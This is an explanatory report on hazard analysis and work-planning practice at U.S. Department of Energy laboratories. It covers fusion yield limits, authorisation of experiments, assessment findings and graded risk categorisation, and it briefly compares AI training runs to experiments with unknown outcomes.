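# Hazard analysis and work planning for research with unknown outcomes

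## Planning for safety when the result is unknown

Hazard analysis means working out, before a job starts, what could cause harm, how, and how badly. The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) requires it of the contractors who run its national laboratories, and university laboratories use versions of it too. It is part of work planning and control, the process by which a laboratory defines, analyses, authorises and carries out a single job. This planning is easiest when somebody can describe the job beforehand, as with replacing a valve. Experiments are harder to plan because people run them to learn something they do not yet know.

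A fusion experiment of 7 April 2025 shows how far a result can depart from a direct precedent. At the National Ignition Facility in California, researchers fire 192 laser beams at a small target of hydrogen fuel, hoping that the fuel will fuse and release more energy than the beams deliver. That day's shot released 8.6 megajoules (MJ), roughly the energy in two kilograms of TNT, from 2.08 MJ of laser light. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility, described the shot as a retest of an improved target design that had earlier given 5 MJ, so the result was about 70 per cent higher than before. After the shot, the laboratory attributed the difference to a better-made target and better laser delivery. Small differences can change the result greatly because target performance is very sensitive to the laser energy delivered (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2025).

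A hazard analysis is essentially a list of things that could go wrong, with their causes and consequences. When that shot came up for approval, nobody could have put "the target will release 8.6 MJ" on the list, because firing the shot was the way to find out.

The planners instead had an upper limit on yield. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Safety*, a chapter of the facility's user guide, a single shot may yield at most 45 MJ, more than five times what the April shot released. Planners can also estimate the maximum yield of a particular experiment. Before the first shot of a new kind of target, staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote a memo that the DOE's archive lists as *Maximum credibly yield for deuteriuim-filled double shell imaging targets* [sic]. They expected between a few times 10¹⁰ and a few times 10¹¹ neutrons. They estimated the target's maximum credible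 yield at 5 × 10¹³, roughly a hundred times the top of the expected range but still under the limit of 10¹⁴ for the category of shot they had in mind.

Setting a limit on fusion yield is useful because planners don't have to predict the result. But this works because physicists know which quantity to limit, and a limit on yield doesn't protect against hazards unrelated to yield.

### Hazard, risk and control

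Safety staff distinguish between a hazard and a risk. *Integration of Hazard Analyses* (2020), a handbook of non-mandatory guidance from the U.S. Department of Energy, defines a hazard as a source of danger (a material, an energy source, an operation) that could harm people, a facility or the environment, however unlikely the harm. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity.

Benzene is the standard example, and the American Chemical Society's *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories* (2015) works through it. Benzene causes cancer in humans, and no laboratory technique changes that hazard, but the risk can be low if a researcher handles small amounts in a working fume hood with suitable gloves. Benzene is also flammable. With a few millilitres on the bench, keeping it away from heat and clutter may be enough, but someone filling bottles from a 55-gallon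 drum also needs extra ventilation, spark protection, electrical grounding, breathing protection and training.

Each of those measures is a control, meaning anything that prevents harm or limits it. A preventive control makes the accident less likely, and a mitigative control makes it less damaging. Safety staff consider controls in a fixed order of preference:

1. Eliminate the hazard, by leaving the benzene out.
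2. Substitute something less dangerous.
3. Engineer a barrier, such as a fume hood, shielding or an interlock that cuts the power when a door opens.
4. Administer, through procedures, training and limits on access.
5. Protect the worker with gloves, goggles or a respirator.

In its version of the hierarchy of controls, the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) adds a step after substitution, which is to use less of the dangerous material. Among engineered barriers, it prefers passive ones to those that have to switch on. Controls close to the hazard rank higher because they protect everyone beyond them, while a respirator protects only its wearer, and only after the dangerous substance is in the air. When a plan relies on protective equipment, the DOE advises treating that as a sign that further analysis might find a better control.

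Research often cannot use the controls at the top of this list, elimination and substitution, because the DOE requires that they not spoil the process that the work needs. In a fusion experiment the release of energy is the purpose, so it cannot be eliminated, and safety depends mainly on engineering controls. *Monte Carlo Simulation of the Prompt Dose Environment* (Khater and Brereton, 2011) describes how designers at the National Ignition Facility chose the thickness of the shield doors to limit the radiation dose in occupied areas from a 20 MJ shot, which is more than twice the energy of the record shot of 2025.

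The analysis has four stages: setting its boundaries, identifying the hazards, evaluating them, and choosing controls. During evaluation, analysts write hazard scenarios, each tracing the chain of events from an initial cause to the harm. They first judge each scenario as if there were no controls, so that they can tell how much each control reduces the risk. To find scenarios, the DOE recommends starting with broad "what if" questions and a checklist. It also warns that people who use checklists blindly can miss hazards and stop thinking creatively. This warning matters more for new experiments, because checklists cover hazards people have already encountered.

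### The facility and the activity inside it

Analysts assess hazards at more than one level. A facility-level analysis examines how operations across a whole building or installation could harm workers, the public and the environment. An activity-level analysis examines mainly how a single job could harm the people doing it.

The 45 MJ ceiling is a facility-level limit. It was set through environmental impact studies, along with limits of 1,200 MJ for a whole year's shots and 8,000 curies for the stock of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. These limits apply to every experiment. A technician about to service a valve in the building also needs to know what is in that particular pipe, how much of it there is, and what it would do to someone exposed to it. The activity-level analysis takes the quantities from the facility-level analysis and applies them to the task.

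Individual fusion shots fall between the two. Under Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Experimental Review Process*, experts compare each shot plan with what the facility has already done safely. They look for laser light scattering back into the optics, debris and shrapnel from the target, an unusual pulse shape, and anything else outside past experience. If they don't agree that the shot is safe and feasible, they report the risks to a manager, who decides whether to accept them. Much of this process protects equipment more than people, but like an activity-level review, it checks whether a particular job fits within the limits already set for the building.

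Findings from individual jobs should also inform the facility-level analysis. The U.S. Department of Energy notes that examining one job closely, for example by studying a chemical exposure, can reveal a hazard that the facility-level analysis covered poorly. Research is likely to reveal more of these hazards than routine work does, and a laboratory that files the two kinds of analysis separately will probably lose some of the findings.

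### The five steps

Whatever the level, DOE sites follow one sequence, which the Department calls Integrated Safety Management. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Integrated Safety Management Policy* (2011) sets out five functions:

1. Define the scope of work: what people will do, in what order of priority, and with what resources.
2. Analyse the hazards of that work.
3. Develop controls and put them in place.
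4. Perform the work within the controls, after confirming that everything is ready.
5. Feed back what the work taught about the controls and the planning.

For a single job, the first three steps produce a work control document, the approved record of the scope, hazards, controls and authorised workers. More hazardous work gets more effort at each step, which the U.S. Department of Energy calls a graded approach. The Department's *Activity-Level Work Planning and Control Implementation* (2014) gives non-mandatory guidance on planning individual jobs this way in its more hazardous nuclear facilities.

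The policy describes the five functions as a continuous cycle, and for research this is its most important feature. Replacing a valve takes roughly one pass through the cycle, but in an experiment, what the researchers learn at step five can change what they want to do at step one, sometimes on the same afternoon.

There is some evidence on where the cycle breaks. Between January 2017 and July 2019 the DOE's independent assessors examined six national laboratories, and they published the common problems in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Lessons Learned from Assessments of Work Planning and Control* (2019). They saw people do the vast majority of the research and operations work safely. They also recorded 35 problems that they could assign to one of the five steps:

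| Step | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Define the work | 4 | 11% |
| Analyse hazards | 10 | 29% |
| Develop controls | 7 | 20% |
| Work within controls | 11 | 31% |
| Feed back | 3 | 9% |

The assessors called poor definition of scope the most significant shortcoming in research planning and found it at all six laboratories. The count alone understates the problem because errors in defining the work show up as errors in later steps. If the scope is vague, analysts do not know which hazards to look for, and researchers cannot tell when they have strayed outside it. During one of the assessors' visits, a researcher picked up radioactive contamination while trying to clean a piece of equipment, which the work control document did not allow.

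### Why research is harder to plan than maintenance

The same assessors looked at maintenance work at three of the laboratories, and at two they found well-defined scopes, planned schedules and good briefings before each job. Three sites is a small sample, and the assessors also found problems with maintenance. Planners had missed hazards at all three sites, and at two the assessors saw workers break the rules for locking out electrical power. Still, the scope of maintenance work was clearly better defined than that of research, and diligence alone cannot remove the causes of that difference.

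One cause is that the steps change. The American Chemical Society calls research "synonymous with change" and gives mostly small examples, such as a different solvent, an older bottle of reagent, a larger batch, a new student or a more humid day. It traces many accidents to changes that nobody recognised as changes. H2tools' *Management of Change*, guidance for people who work with hydrogen, says that researchers vary parameters in the normal course of an experiment. It therefore asks for a review by the operator, the supervisor and at least one outside expert even after minor changes. In a laboratory that changes something every day, that means a lot of reviews, and people understandably skip them.

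Another cause is that few people have done the task before, and often nobody has. A maintenance planner can ask mechanics who have replaced the same valve many times, but a researcher trying a new synthesis has to guess from the published literature and some experience with similar reactions.

In research, the person who knows most about the hazards is usually the one doing the work. Battelle's *The Safe Conduct of Research*, a booklet from an organisation that helps to run several of the national laboratories, makes it a rule that researchers should know the hazards of their own work better than anyone else. That is sensible, but it weakens the usual check on a plan. In maintenance, a planner, a foreman and a craft worker can each judge the plan from their own experience. A reviewer of a new experiment depends heavily on what the researcher tells them, and the researcher may have a blind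 spot or an interest in getting started. Battelle therefore puts two more layers behind the researcher, first the staff responsible for the room or instrument and then the managers, and expects both to understand the work going on.

Expertise also has a drawback when it isn't written down. The U.S. Department of Energy assessors observed that a researcher who knows an experiment can often recognize its hazards even when the scope is badly written. Visitors and students, who may do the next run, are less likely to recognize them.

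### Three kinds of surprise

Surprises occur even with a good plan. Sorting them into three kinds helps, because each calls for a different defence. A condition may differ from the plan, an effect may be larger than expected, or a hazard may appear that nobody had listed. Battelle's booklet contains an example of each.

In 2011 a senior technician had to heat a sample under argon gas while the usual oven was out for repair. He used another furnace and ran the gas line in under its door. The line left a gap that kept the door switch from engaging, so the heating elements had no power. He wedged a small block against the switch, finished the job and left the block in place. Days later a junior technician followed the same method. As he lowered the door, the metal gas line touched a live heating element and he got a mild shock. The switch should have cut the power while the door was open, but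 the block kept it engaged. Each adjustment was reasonable problem-solving, but together they disabled a control whose purpose the senior technician did not understand.

The larger-than-expected effect occurred in 2013, when a researcher and a guest were bubbling steam through a vessel of molten salt. They had left the top open so that they could watch the bubbles. Pressure built up and then released, throwing steam and molten salt over one of them and injuring an arm and shoulder, the chest and the left side of the head. They knew about the steam and hot salt but had not allowed for the force of the release. Researchers had used the open arrangement for two years of early testing without management's knowledge, and no current work control document covered it. Those two years may well have made it look safer than it was.

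The unlisted hazard was electrical. A researcher who was also a qualified electrical worker was trying to restart an experimental device that would not go into standby. He was focused on the 28-volt supply to the control panel. Inside the cabinet he found a tripped breaker on the 480-volt supply upstream and reset it without protective equipment. This set off an arc flash, a violent electrical discharge through the air, which missed him but left his ears ringing for a while. An electrician would have thought of the 480 volts at once, and the laboratory's training told staff to call one whenever the cause of a trip was unclear. Some hazards, though, are on nobody's list. The American Chemical Society includes the creation of materials with unknown hazards among its examples of change.

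A ceiling like the 45 MJ limit protects against effects that are larger than expected, provided someone has set it high enough and built for it. It would not have helped with the furnace, where the remedy was to notice that the work no longer matched the plan. It also does not help with hazards missing from the list. For those, the best advice in the guidance is to involve people with different knowledge and to start small.

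A training run, the computation that produces or further trains an AI model, raises the same question, because developers must choose controls without fully knowing what the finished model will be able to do. It is much less obvious which quantity, if any, they could use the way a fusion laboratory uses megajoules.

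## How a national laboratory authorises an experiment

At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in California, managers first authorise an experiment, and then each person who will work on it needs their own authorisation. This rule covers short-term, unusual and unpredictable work as well as routine jobs, but exempts people who only do things that the general public commonly does (Berkeley Lab, 2025).

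In an invented example, a chemist wants to make a porous powder that soaks up carbon dioxide, using a recipe slightly different from published ones, and to measure how much gas it holds. She will mix a zinc salt with an organic compound in methanol, wash and dry the powder that forms, pack a gram of it into a glass tube and pass carbon dioxide through. A postdoctoral researcher and a summer student will help. The work is ordinary bench chemistry, but nobody knows how much gas the new powder will hold.

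### Who writes the scope

At Berkeley Lab, the person who will direct the work also writes its scope. Each division appoints project leads, who divide their work into activities and choose an activity lead for each one. Here the chemist is the activity lead, and the head of her research group is the project lead. The chemist describes the work in Activity Manager, the laboratory's online planning system. Once her managers approve the entry, it becomes the work control document.

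A broad description is enough for a low-hazard job. For anything more hazardous, the laboratory asks for details of the materials, the equipment and any steps that need special instructions. The chemist might write that the team will make up to ten grams of powder per batch in a fume hood at room temperature, with up to 200 millilitres of methanol. The team would then test one gram at a time, using only carbon dioxide or nitrogen at close to atmospheric pressure. Limits like these matter most in hazardous work, where the laboratory suggests that activity leads also name the tasks that workers may not do.

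She could save time by copying an older activity, because Activity Manager carries over everything except the list of workers, but the copy would include the hazards of someone else's experiment. She can also invite colleagues to edit the draft. Suppose the postdoctoral researcher does so and notices that the washed powder will still contain methanol when it goes into a hot drying oven, where the vapour could catch fire. They agree to let it dry in the fume hood first. The software would probably not have flagged this, since "methanol" and "oven" are both ordinary entries on their own.

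An experiment's scope of work does not include a predicted result, which is awkward for planning systems developed for maintenance and production. In *Revitalizing Integrated Safety Management*, D'Agostino (2006) sent the federal managers of the nuclear weapons sites a list of what a good planning process should include. One item was a statement, before the job starts, of how to tell whether it has succeeded. D'Agostino acknowledged that this may not apply to research whose outcome is unknown, and asked for a written justification when planners leave it out.

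The chemist therefore limits what goes into the experiment, because the powder cannot absorb more carbon dioxide than she passes through the tube, however well it works. Input limits work here because a gram of powder can have only a small effect. They are less useful when a small change in the input can cause a large effect, as with the fusion targets at Livermore.

### Identifying the hazards and choosing controls

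Next she lists the experiment's hazards by choosing from a menu in Activity Manager, which goes from broad categories to specific ones. The laboratory's safety division has already given each hazard a risk level from 1 to 3, and the highest level on her list determines how much review the experiment gets. Common solvents such as methanol count as moderate, so her experiment is level 2.

If a hazard is not on the menu, the chemist has to contact a safety specialist. This is the weak point for new work, as it is with checklists, because she has to notice the omission without a prompt from the software.

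The software proposes controls for each hazard. Some are compulsory because a regulation or laboratory policy requires them. Others are recommendations, which she may switch off, but any she leaves on become compulsory for the whole team. The software also shows her the most serious hazards of other activities in the same room. If a neighbour is using a flammable gas, she can add a control for it.

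Many of the standard controls are deliberately vague. "Wear chemically resistant gloves" fits hundreds of experiments, and the laboratory expects the activity lead to specify the gloves for each task. *Integrated Work Management* (Simpson, 2017), a course for people who write work documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains that if the document leaves the choice open, workers have to make it in the middle of the job, and they may choose badly or find that the right equipment is not there. The course also warns against adding unnecessary controls, because people are unwilling to wear uncomfortable protective equipment, and bulky equipment can restrict their movement or vision.

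### Who reviews the plan

When the chemist releases her plan for approval, Activity Manager automatically records her own approval. Her project lead must then approve the plan. At level 2 the division's safety coordinator also gets a notification, and each division decides whether to require the coordinator's approval. Some divisions don't, so the only other person who must approve the plan is the project lead, who heads her group and presumably wants the experiment done.

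Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee uses a work control document called a Research Safety Summary. The principal investigator writes it with a safety contact and specialists, using a web tool that prompts them for hazards and controls. A qualified safety and health professional reviews every summary, however low the risk. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Work Planning and Control Assessment at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory* (2019) identified the requirement to review all work as a best practice.

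At Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, the *Work Planning and Control Procedure* (2017) separates approving a plan from authorising the work. A group leader may do both for most jobs, but for the most demanding ones a safety committee must approve the plan and the division director must authorise the work. The Physics Division also has a safety coordinator check the written procedures.

An accident at Los Alamos shows how an outside reviewer can help. On 20 March 2009, a technician came into contact with about 3,570 volts and suffered only small burns on the hand and stomach. According to Simpson, investigators found that the hazard analysis had been done without an appropriate specialist, so nobody had properly evaluated the electrical hazards or their controls.

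The number of signatures is a poor guide to how much review took place. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ESD Off-Site* (2012), a public Research Safety Summary for a climate experiment in a Minnesota peat bog, has two final approvals, one from the group leader and one from the division's work authority. The same manager entered both, 15 seconds apart. The second approval cannot have added much, though the summary also names five required reviewers, so other people had presumably read it by then.

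### Authorising each worker

Approving the plan does not authorise anyone to start work. When the chemist adds the postdoctoral researcher and the student to the activity, Activity Manager sets both to "not authorised to work". She then decides whether each may work under supervision, unsupervised but with someone else present, or alone.

Before she lets someone work unsupervised at Berkeley Lab, she must check their formal training, confirm that they have had on-the-job training for this activity, and watch them work to judge whether they are proficient. She can waive a course if the person will not do the task it covers. The postdoctoral researcher might work unsupervised straight away, while the student works under supervision and does not handle the gas cylinders. Nobody may work alone if the hazards, even with the controls in place, could leave them unable to save themselves or call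 for help. Finally, the postdoctoral researcher and the student both read the plan and accept its conditions.

Supervisors also get a notification about the work their staff have joined, but they have to approve only the most hazardous activities.

Argonne National Laboratory advises managers to choose workers who understand why a task is done as it is, because they are better able to limit the damage or find another way when the unexpected happens. The technician in Battelle's furnace story, who wedged a block against a door switch, knew how to run a furnace but not what the switch was for.

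When the U.S. Department of Energy reviewed six laboratories between 2017 and 2019, only two had an effective way for supervisors to confirm, before work began, that everyone had completed the training that the work control document required. Some work therefore went ahead without that check.

### When the experiment changes

Suppose the powder absorbs four times as much carbon dioxide as the published powders. The chemist wonders whether it would also absorb hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas that producers must remove from raw natural gas before selling it. The tube is already set up, and a cylinder of hydrogen sulphide is two rooms away.

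She can run more carbon dioxide tests that afternoon because the scope covers them. For hydrogen sulphide she has to edit the plan. Activity Manager makes a copy for her to edit and leaves the approved version in force, so the team can continue the original experiment. Because toxic gas is a level 3 hazard, a safety liaison and a specialist in that hazard must review the scope, the hazards and the controls, and they may inspect the room. Once they agree, the plan goes to the project lead, the safety coordinator and the division director. The supervisors must approve each worker's part in it, and the workers must accept the new conditions. Approval will then last one year instead of the original plan's two.

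This is slow, and she knows the test itself would take twenty minutes. The temptation to just try it is probably strongest after an exciting result.

At Argonne National Laboratory, a change to the scope, its limits, the hazards or the controls requires new approval and authorisation, but a purely editorial correction does not. Workers must also stop if they realise they are outside the limits. Every plan expires after about a year unless somebody reviews and re-approves it.

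The researchers on the Minnesota experiment planned eventually to warm plots of bog by up to 8°C and to raise the carbon dioxide around some of them. Their 2012 summary covered only the coming year's surveys and sampling, with hazards such as ticks, dehydration, ladders and petrol for the generator. The team had to revise it to add the new hazards and controls before starting any further phase of laboratory or field work. This seems a sensible approach for research, since a plan for year four written in year one would mostly be guesswork.

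Some changes are harder to spot than a new gas cylinder. Powders like this one warm up as they absorb gas, so a powder that absorbs four times as much will also give off more heat. This hardly matters with one gram in a glass tube, but the chemist has learned something about a hazard even though the written scope is unchanged. Berkeley Lab asks for a new review when the work, the hazards or the controls change significantly. In practice, the activity lead is the first to decide whether a change is significant, and she has an incentive to avoid delaying the next run.

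### Narrow documents and broad ones

The chemist could have avoided most of this paperwork by writing a broader scope. "Synthesis and gas testing of porous materials" would have covered every powder and gas her group is likely to use for years. One document would replace dozens and need far fewer revisions.

In Oak Ridge's Chemical Sciences Division, each research group typically worked under one broad Research Safety Summary, which was likely to cover dozens of bench experiments in several rooms. Assessors from the U.S. Department of Energy found that these summaries set the outer limits of a project well and passed on the laboratory's general rules, but were poorly suited to particular tasks. One group's exposure assessment, which covers what workers might breathe in or get on their skin, described the job as "lab scale chemistry with corrosives, toxics, carcinogens, reproductive and skin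 absorption hazards" and gave a single set of controls for all of them.

That group's summary included hydrofluoric acid, for which general precautions are not enough. Elsewhere at Oak Ridge, the assessors found the same acid treated much more carefully in a radiochemical centre that used narrower summaries. Workers there used it only occasionally, inside a sealed glovebox, and the planners thought exposure very unlikely. The planners still set out the acid's hazards in detail in their summary, required special training, and told workers to keep calcium gluconate, which treats the burns, within reach.

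A narrow document is safer as long as it is up to date, but it goes out of date more quickly because it contains more facts that can change. In 2012, radiation safety staff at the radiochemical centre wrote a technical paper that justified leaving out air sampling during certain jobs, partly because every laboratory there had fixed air samplers. The centre later removed the samplers from some of the rooms, but technicians were still relying on the paper when the assessors arrived in January 2019.

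Simpson notes that splitting the work among many narrow documents makes each one simpler but can leave gaps between them, or doubt about who does what. If one document covers making the powder and another covers testing it, the drying step could easily be left out of both.

People also stop reading broad documents. In the 2019 review, the U.S. Department of Energy found that work control documents at three of the six laboratories were too big and unwieldy to be of much use. Research staff seldom looked at them except when a new colleague arrived or the annual review was due.

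Oak Ridge responded by keeping the broad summary and adding a separate, shorter analysis for each experiment under it, called an activity-based hazard analysis. The summary sets the limits, and the researcher makes sure that there is an analysis specific to the task. This can be, for example, an operating procedure, a standard analytical method, or a one-off form pasted into a laboratory notebook. Under this system the chemist's group would have one summary for porous materials, and she would write a short analysis for the hydrogen sulphide test. If the summary did not already allow toxic gases, she would have to revise it first.

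The assessors watched five experiments in five different groups of the division. All five had some kind of analysis, as the rules required. Two described the tasks in too little detail to identify the hazards, and in two the analysis missed or failed to quantify some hazards. The experiments with written procedures did well. One group, which was spraying coatings that contained nanomaterials (extremely fine particles whose effects on the lungs are a concern), had a detailed description of the work and its own exposure assessment. The weak controls were in the two experiments that relied on the notebook form, so the poor task descriptions and incomplete analyses were probably in those two as well.

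Five experiments is a very small sample, but the pattern is plausible. Writing a procedure makes the writer go through the steps in order, which tends to reveal the hazards, whereas a form with a box marked "hazards" can be filled in from memory. The remedy also leaves the most specific part of the analysis to the researcher, who knows the experiment best but is the least patient with the form.

### What assessors found at six laboratories

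The 2019 review covered six laboratories: Argonne, Fermilab, Idaho, Livermore, Oak Ridge and Savannah River. At each one, assessors from an office independent of the laboratory's managers read work documents, interviewed staff and watched people work.

The U.S. Department of Energy counted five findings and 33 deficiencies. A finding is a problem serious enough that the site must draw up a formal plan to correct it. Three findings concerned hazard analysis, one concerned controls, and one concerned work done outside those controls. Three deficiencies were faults in a laboratory's overall system, so only 35 of the 38 problems could be assigned to one of the five planning steps.

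The assessors also found that planners at all six laboratories had missed hazards or analysed them poorly. Planners most often overlooked chemical hazards, followed by electrical and radiological ones. At five laboratories, some controls were missing or badly worded. For example, "use appropriate PPE" (personal protective equipment) leaves the worker to decide what is appropriate.

At two laboratories, researchers had worked outside the written scope. The assessors describe this as scope "creep", in which work gradually moves past what the document allows. Someone adds a cleaning step or a new sample, or runs the equipment a little hotter, and each change seems too small to need a new approval. The researcher described earlier, who was contaminated while cleaning equipment, was doing work that neither his instructions nor his radiation permit covered. The U.S. Department of Energy recommended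 writing explicit boundaries into the scope so that researchers know when to stop and ask.

The assessors' figures do not obviously support their view that poor scope definition was the most significant weakness in research planning. None of the four problems they counted in the definition of the work was a finding. They also examined 290 reports of incidents related to work planning that the six laboratories filed between January 2015 and July 2019. Of these reports, 9 per cent involved the definition of the work, compared with 30 per cent for hazard analysis and 30 per cent for working within controls.

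Their reasoning was that a vague scope causes errors at later steps. Broad documents often list hazards and controls together without connecting them to particular steps, because nobody has written the steps down. Workers then cannot tell which control belongs to which task. After an incident, whoever classifies it will see a missing glove or an unlisted chemical, and may well never ask whether a better description of the job would have revealed the problem.

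The argument is good, but the review does not prove it, because the assessors did not compare accident rates between laboratories with good scopes and bad ones. A good scope is also not enough by itself. At Oak Ridge's radiochemical centre, where the scopes were well defined, the procedure required workers to check their hands and arms for contamination each time they took them out of the glovebox gloves. Only one of five workers initially did so, and when asked, the workers were not fully aware of the rule.

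The figures also call for caution because the sample is not random. The Department chose three of the six laboratories because managers had asked for an assessment. The number of incident reports ranged from 14 at one laboratory to 101 at another, which may reflect size and reporting habits as much as safety. The laboratory with 101 reports hardly ever linked them to a planning step. Excluding that laboratory, the share of reports involving hazard analysis rises from 30 to 43 per cent, while the share involving scope stays at about 11 per cent. The vast majority of the work that the assessors watched was done safely, and the Department judged that planning had improved since its previous review in 2016.

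The evidence is also getting old, though the U.S. Department of Energy has continued to assess individual sites. Its *Most Recent Safety Assessment Documents* includes a February 2024 assessment of work planning at the National Criticality Experiments Research Center in Nevada. The Department's *Independent Assessment of Safety Training at Oak Ridge National Laboratory* (2025) is more recent but was mainly about training. Assessors observed 60 work activities in research and maintenance between May and July 2025 and identified no significant concerns. Researchers still needed a Research Safety Summary, and training officers contacted the principal investigator whenever a new person needed authorising under one.

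The assessors did not revisit whether the summaries described the experiments well. They found that Oak Ridge had no laboratory-wide minimum requirements for on-the-job training or for how the person responsible for a piece of equipment approves a new user. A newcomer to an experiment depends on this training when the written scope lacks detail.

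## How much scrutiny an experiment gets

The chemist's hydrogen sulphide test needed far more reviewers than her carbon dioxide test because Berkeley Lab's safety staff had already assigned toxic gases a higher risk level. Grading this way saves a lot of effort, but somebody has to judge how dangerous the work is before anyone has analysed it closely, which is awkward when the work is new.

Contractors who run the DOE's nuclear facilities have a legal duty to grade. Under the Department's nuclear safety rule, 10 CFR 830, a graded approach means that how much a contractor analyses, writes down and does to meet each requirement should be in proportion to seven factors. The Department of Energy's *Graded Approach*, a page that quotes the definition, lists them:

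1. the relative importance to safety, safeguards (keeping track of nuclear material) and security
2. the magnitude of any hazard involved
3. the life cycle stage of the facility
4. the programmatic mission of the facility, meaning what it is for
5. the particular characteristics of the facility
6. the relative importance of radiological and non-radiological hazards
7. any other relevant factor

The list does not include novelty. An unfamiliar process could get extra scrutiny under the fifth or seventh factor, but someone has to argue for it. Other factors can reduce scrutiny. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-3009-94*, a standard for writing safety analyses, a simple facility in the lowest regulated category, or one with a short operating life, may need only a limited but adequate analysis.

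The Code of Federal Regulations' *Graded approach* (2020) requires contractors to document the basis for their grading and send it to the DOE. They may not grade technical safety requirements, which are binding limits on how a facility operates, or the process for unreviewed safety questions, which deals with changes and discoveries that the safety analysis may not cover.

### Grading a building by what it holds

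For a whole nuclear facility, the DOE grades mainly by the quantity of radioactive material inside. The Department of Energy's *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018) has four levels:

| Category | Potential consequences of an accident | What usually puts a facility there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Significant off the site | A large reactor, typically 20 megawatts or more |
| 2 | Significant on the site, beyond the immediate area | A smaller reactor, material above the Category 2 thresholds, or a possible chain reaction |
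| 3 | Significant only locally | Material at or above the Category 3 thresholds |
| Below 3 | Less than any of these | Material under the Category 3 thresholds |

For each radioactive substance, the Category 3 threshold is the amount whose release would give someone 30 metres away a dose of 10 rem, twice the 5 rem that international limits once allowed a worker in a year. The Category 2 threshold is the amount that would give a dose of 1 rem at just under 300 metres. Thresholds vary widely because some substances do far more damage in the body than others. The Category 2 threshold is 258,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) for cobalt-60 and 67.6 curies for plutonium-239.

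Most facilities hold a mixture, so analysts divide the quantity of each substance by its own threshold and add up the results. Suppose a building holds 0.4 of the Category 3 threshold of one material and 0.7 of the threshold of another:

$$\frac{Q_1}{TQ_1} + \frac{Q_2}{TQ_2} = 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1$$

Here Q is the quantity in the building and TQ is the threshold quantity. Neither material reaches its threshold alone, but the total is at least 1.0, so the building moves up to Category 3. The ratios are added because the doses add up too. On the standard's assumptions, the two materials would give somebody 30 metres away roughly 4 rem and 7 rem, and the total of 11 rem is over the limit of 10. If the operator ships out enough of the second material to bring its Q/TQ down to 0.5, the total falls to 0.9 and the building drops back below Category 3.

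This is only a screening step. Analysts can then consider the material's form and what might disperse it. Suppose the second material is phosphorus-32. Its threshold is based on an accident releasing half of it, as if it were highly volatile or combustible. For phosphorus-32 in a solid or dissolved in water, the Department of Energy suggests that one-hundredth may be a better figure. That would raise the threshold 50-fold, provided that no other route of exposure becomes the limiting one. The material's share would fall from 0.7 to 0.014 and the total to about 0.41, putting the building below Category 3 again with the same inventory.

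Elsewhere the method is deliberately pessimistic. If the inventory varies, analysts must use its maximum. They must assess each accident as if no controls existed, and they should not dismiss a physically possible operating accident just because they estimate its likelihood to be below a cut-off such as one in a million per year. They may leave out an accident if physical laws rule it out, or if it would take a long sequence of unlikely human errors that nobody would have a reason to make. A separate test applies to material that can sustain a chain reaction. A building that holds more than certain masses of it starts in Category 2, unless analysts can show, without relying on the building's own safety equipment, that a chain reaction is impossible there.

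Much research falls outside these categories. The rule does not cover accelerators or activities that use radioactive material only incidentally, such as experiments with small sources in an analytical laboratory. People planning that work need another way to grade it.

### Grading a task by its likely harm

Jefferson Lab, an accelerator laboratory in Virginia, uses risk codes under its *Work Planning, Control, and Authorization Process* (2018), which applies to all work by employees, visiting users and subcontractors. Each step of a task gets a code that combines ratings of how bad an accident would be and how probable it is.

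Two completed worksheets from Jefferson Lab show how the ratings combine. *Hazard Analysis and Mitigation for LERF RF Operations* covers tests of cryomodules, the refrigerated units that accelerate a particle beam. The *Task Hazard Analysis (THA) Worksheet* (2011) covers work at height.

| Hazard | Consequence | Probability | Code before controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum failure in a cryomodule | Low | Low | 1 |
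| Hoist failure while lifting a pipe into place | Medium | Low | 2 |
| Radio waves leaking from a badly assembled joint | Medium | Medium | 3 |
| Electric shock while preparing a cryomodule | High | Low | 3 |
| Unqualified worker on a ladder close to live conductors | High | Medium | 4 |
| Ionising radiation from a cryomodule at high power | High | High | 4 |

Jefferson Lab's *Work Planning, Control, and Authorization Procedure* (2012), a draft revision of the rules, allows a task coded below 2 to go ahead after a pre-job briefing. For a task coded 2, the worker and supervisor first meet to discuss the hazards and agree on the code. An approved work control document must cover any task coded above 2, and if none does, somebody must write one with a formal task hazard analysis. This requirement doesn't apply if standard protective measures alone bring the code down to 2 or less. In a flow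 chart from Jefferson Lab (2008), these measures include gloves, hard hats, safety glasses and engineered safeguards that are already in place and reviewed.

For example, the cryomodule worksheet rated both the consequence and the probability of leaking radio waves as medium, which gives a 3, so the task needed a formal document. The controls were a set pattern for tightening the bolts, a survey for leaks after assembly, and interlocks to keep people out of the test area at high power. With those in place, the hazard's rating fell to 1.

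Apart from the standard measures, the code before controls determines how much paperwork is needed. This seems right, because authors tend to be optimistic at that stage and could otherwise avoid a formal analysis by overrating controls that nobody has checked. On the work-at-height worksheet, the five hazards started with codes from 2 to 4, and all ended at 1. This may be fair, since harnesses and guard rails work, but the worksheet doesn't explain the final codes.

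The ratings are also not entirely consistent. The cryomodule worksheet lists several hazards with medium consequence and low probability. It codes most of them 2, but it codes the risk of getting a hand caught in moving equipment 1. This probably made no difference, because the same job included a hazard coded 4. For a small job, it would have decided whether the worker had to talk to a supervisor first.

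Risk codes are also not added together. Jefferson Lab takes the highest code on the worksheet, so a job with five hazards coded 2 is still a 2. If the DOE treated radioactive materials the same way, the building with 0.4 and 0.7 would have stayed below Category 3. The 2012 draft addresses this only for tasks that need two or more temporary permits, where a safety officer decides whether the combined hazards call for a fuller procedure.

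### What the grader has to know beforehand

An analyst needs an inventory of the materials in a building to assign it a hazard category. Staff can measure this inventory or take it from records before work starts. It does not depend on what an experiment will show or whether anyone has done the experiment before.

Assigning a risk code requires estimating a probability. The author had good grounds for choosing "low" for the hoist, because it can take five times the load and staff test it every year. A new experiment may have no comparable record, so the researcher has to guess from similar work, and also guess which work is similar. A run of uneventful trials can also mislead. In one case, researchers used an open vessel of molten salt for two years before it injured someone.

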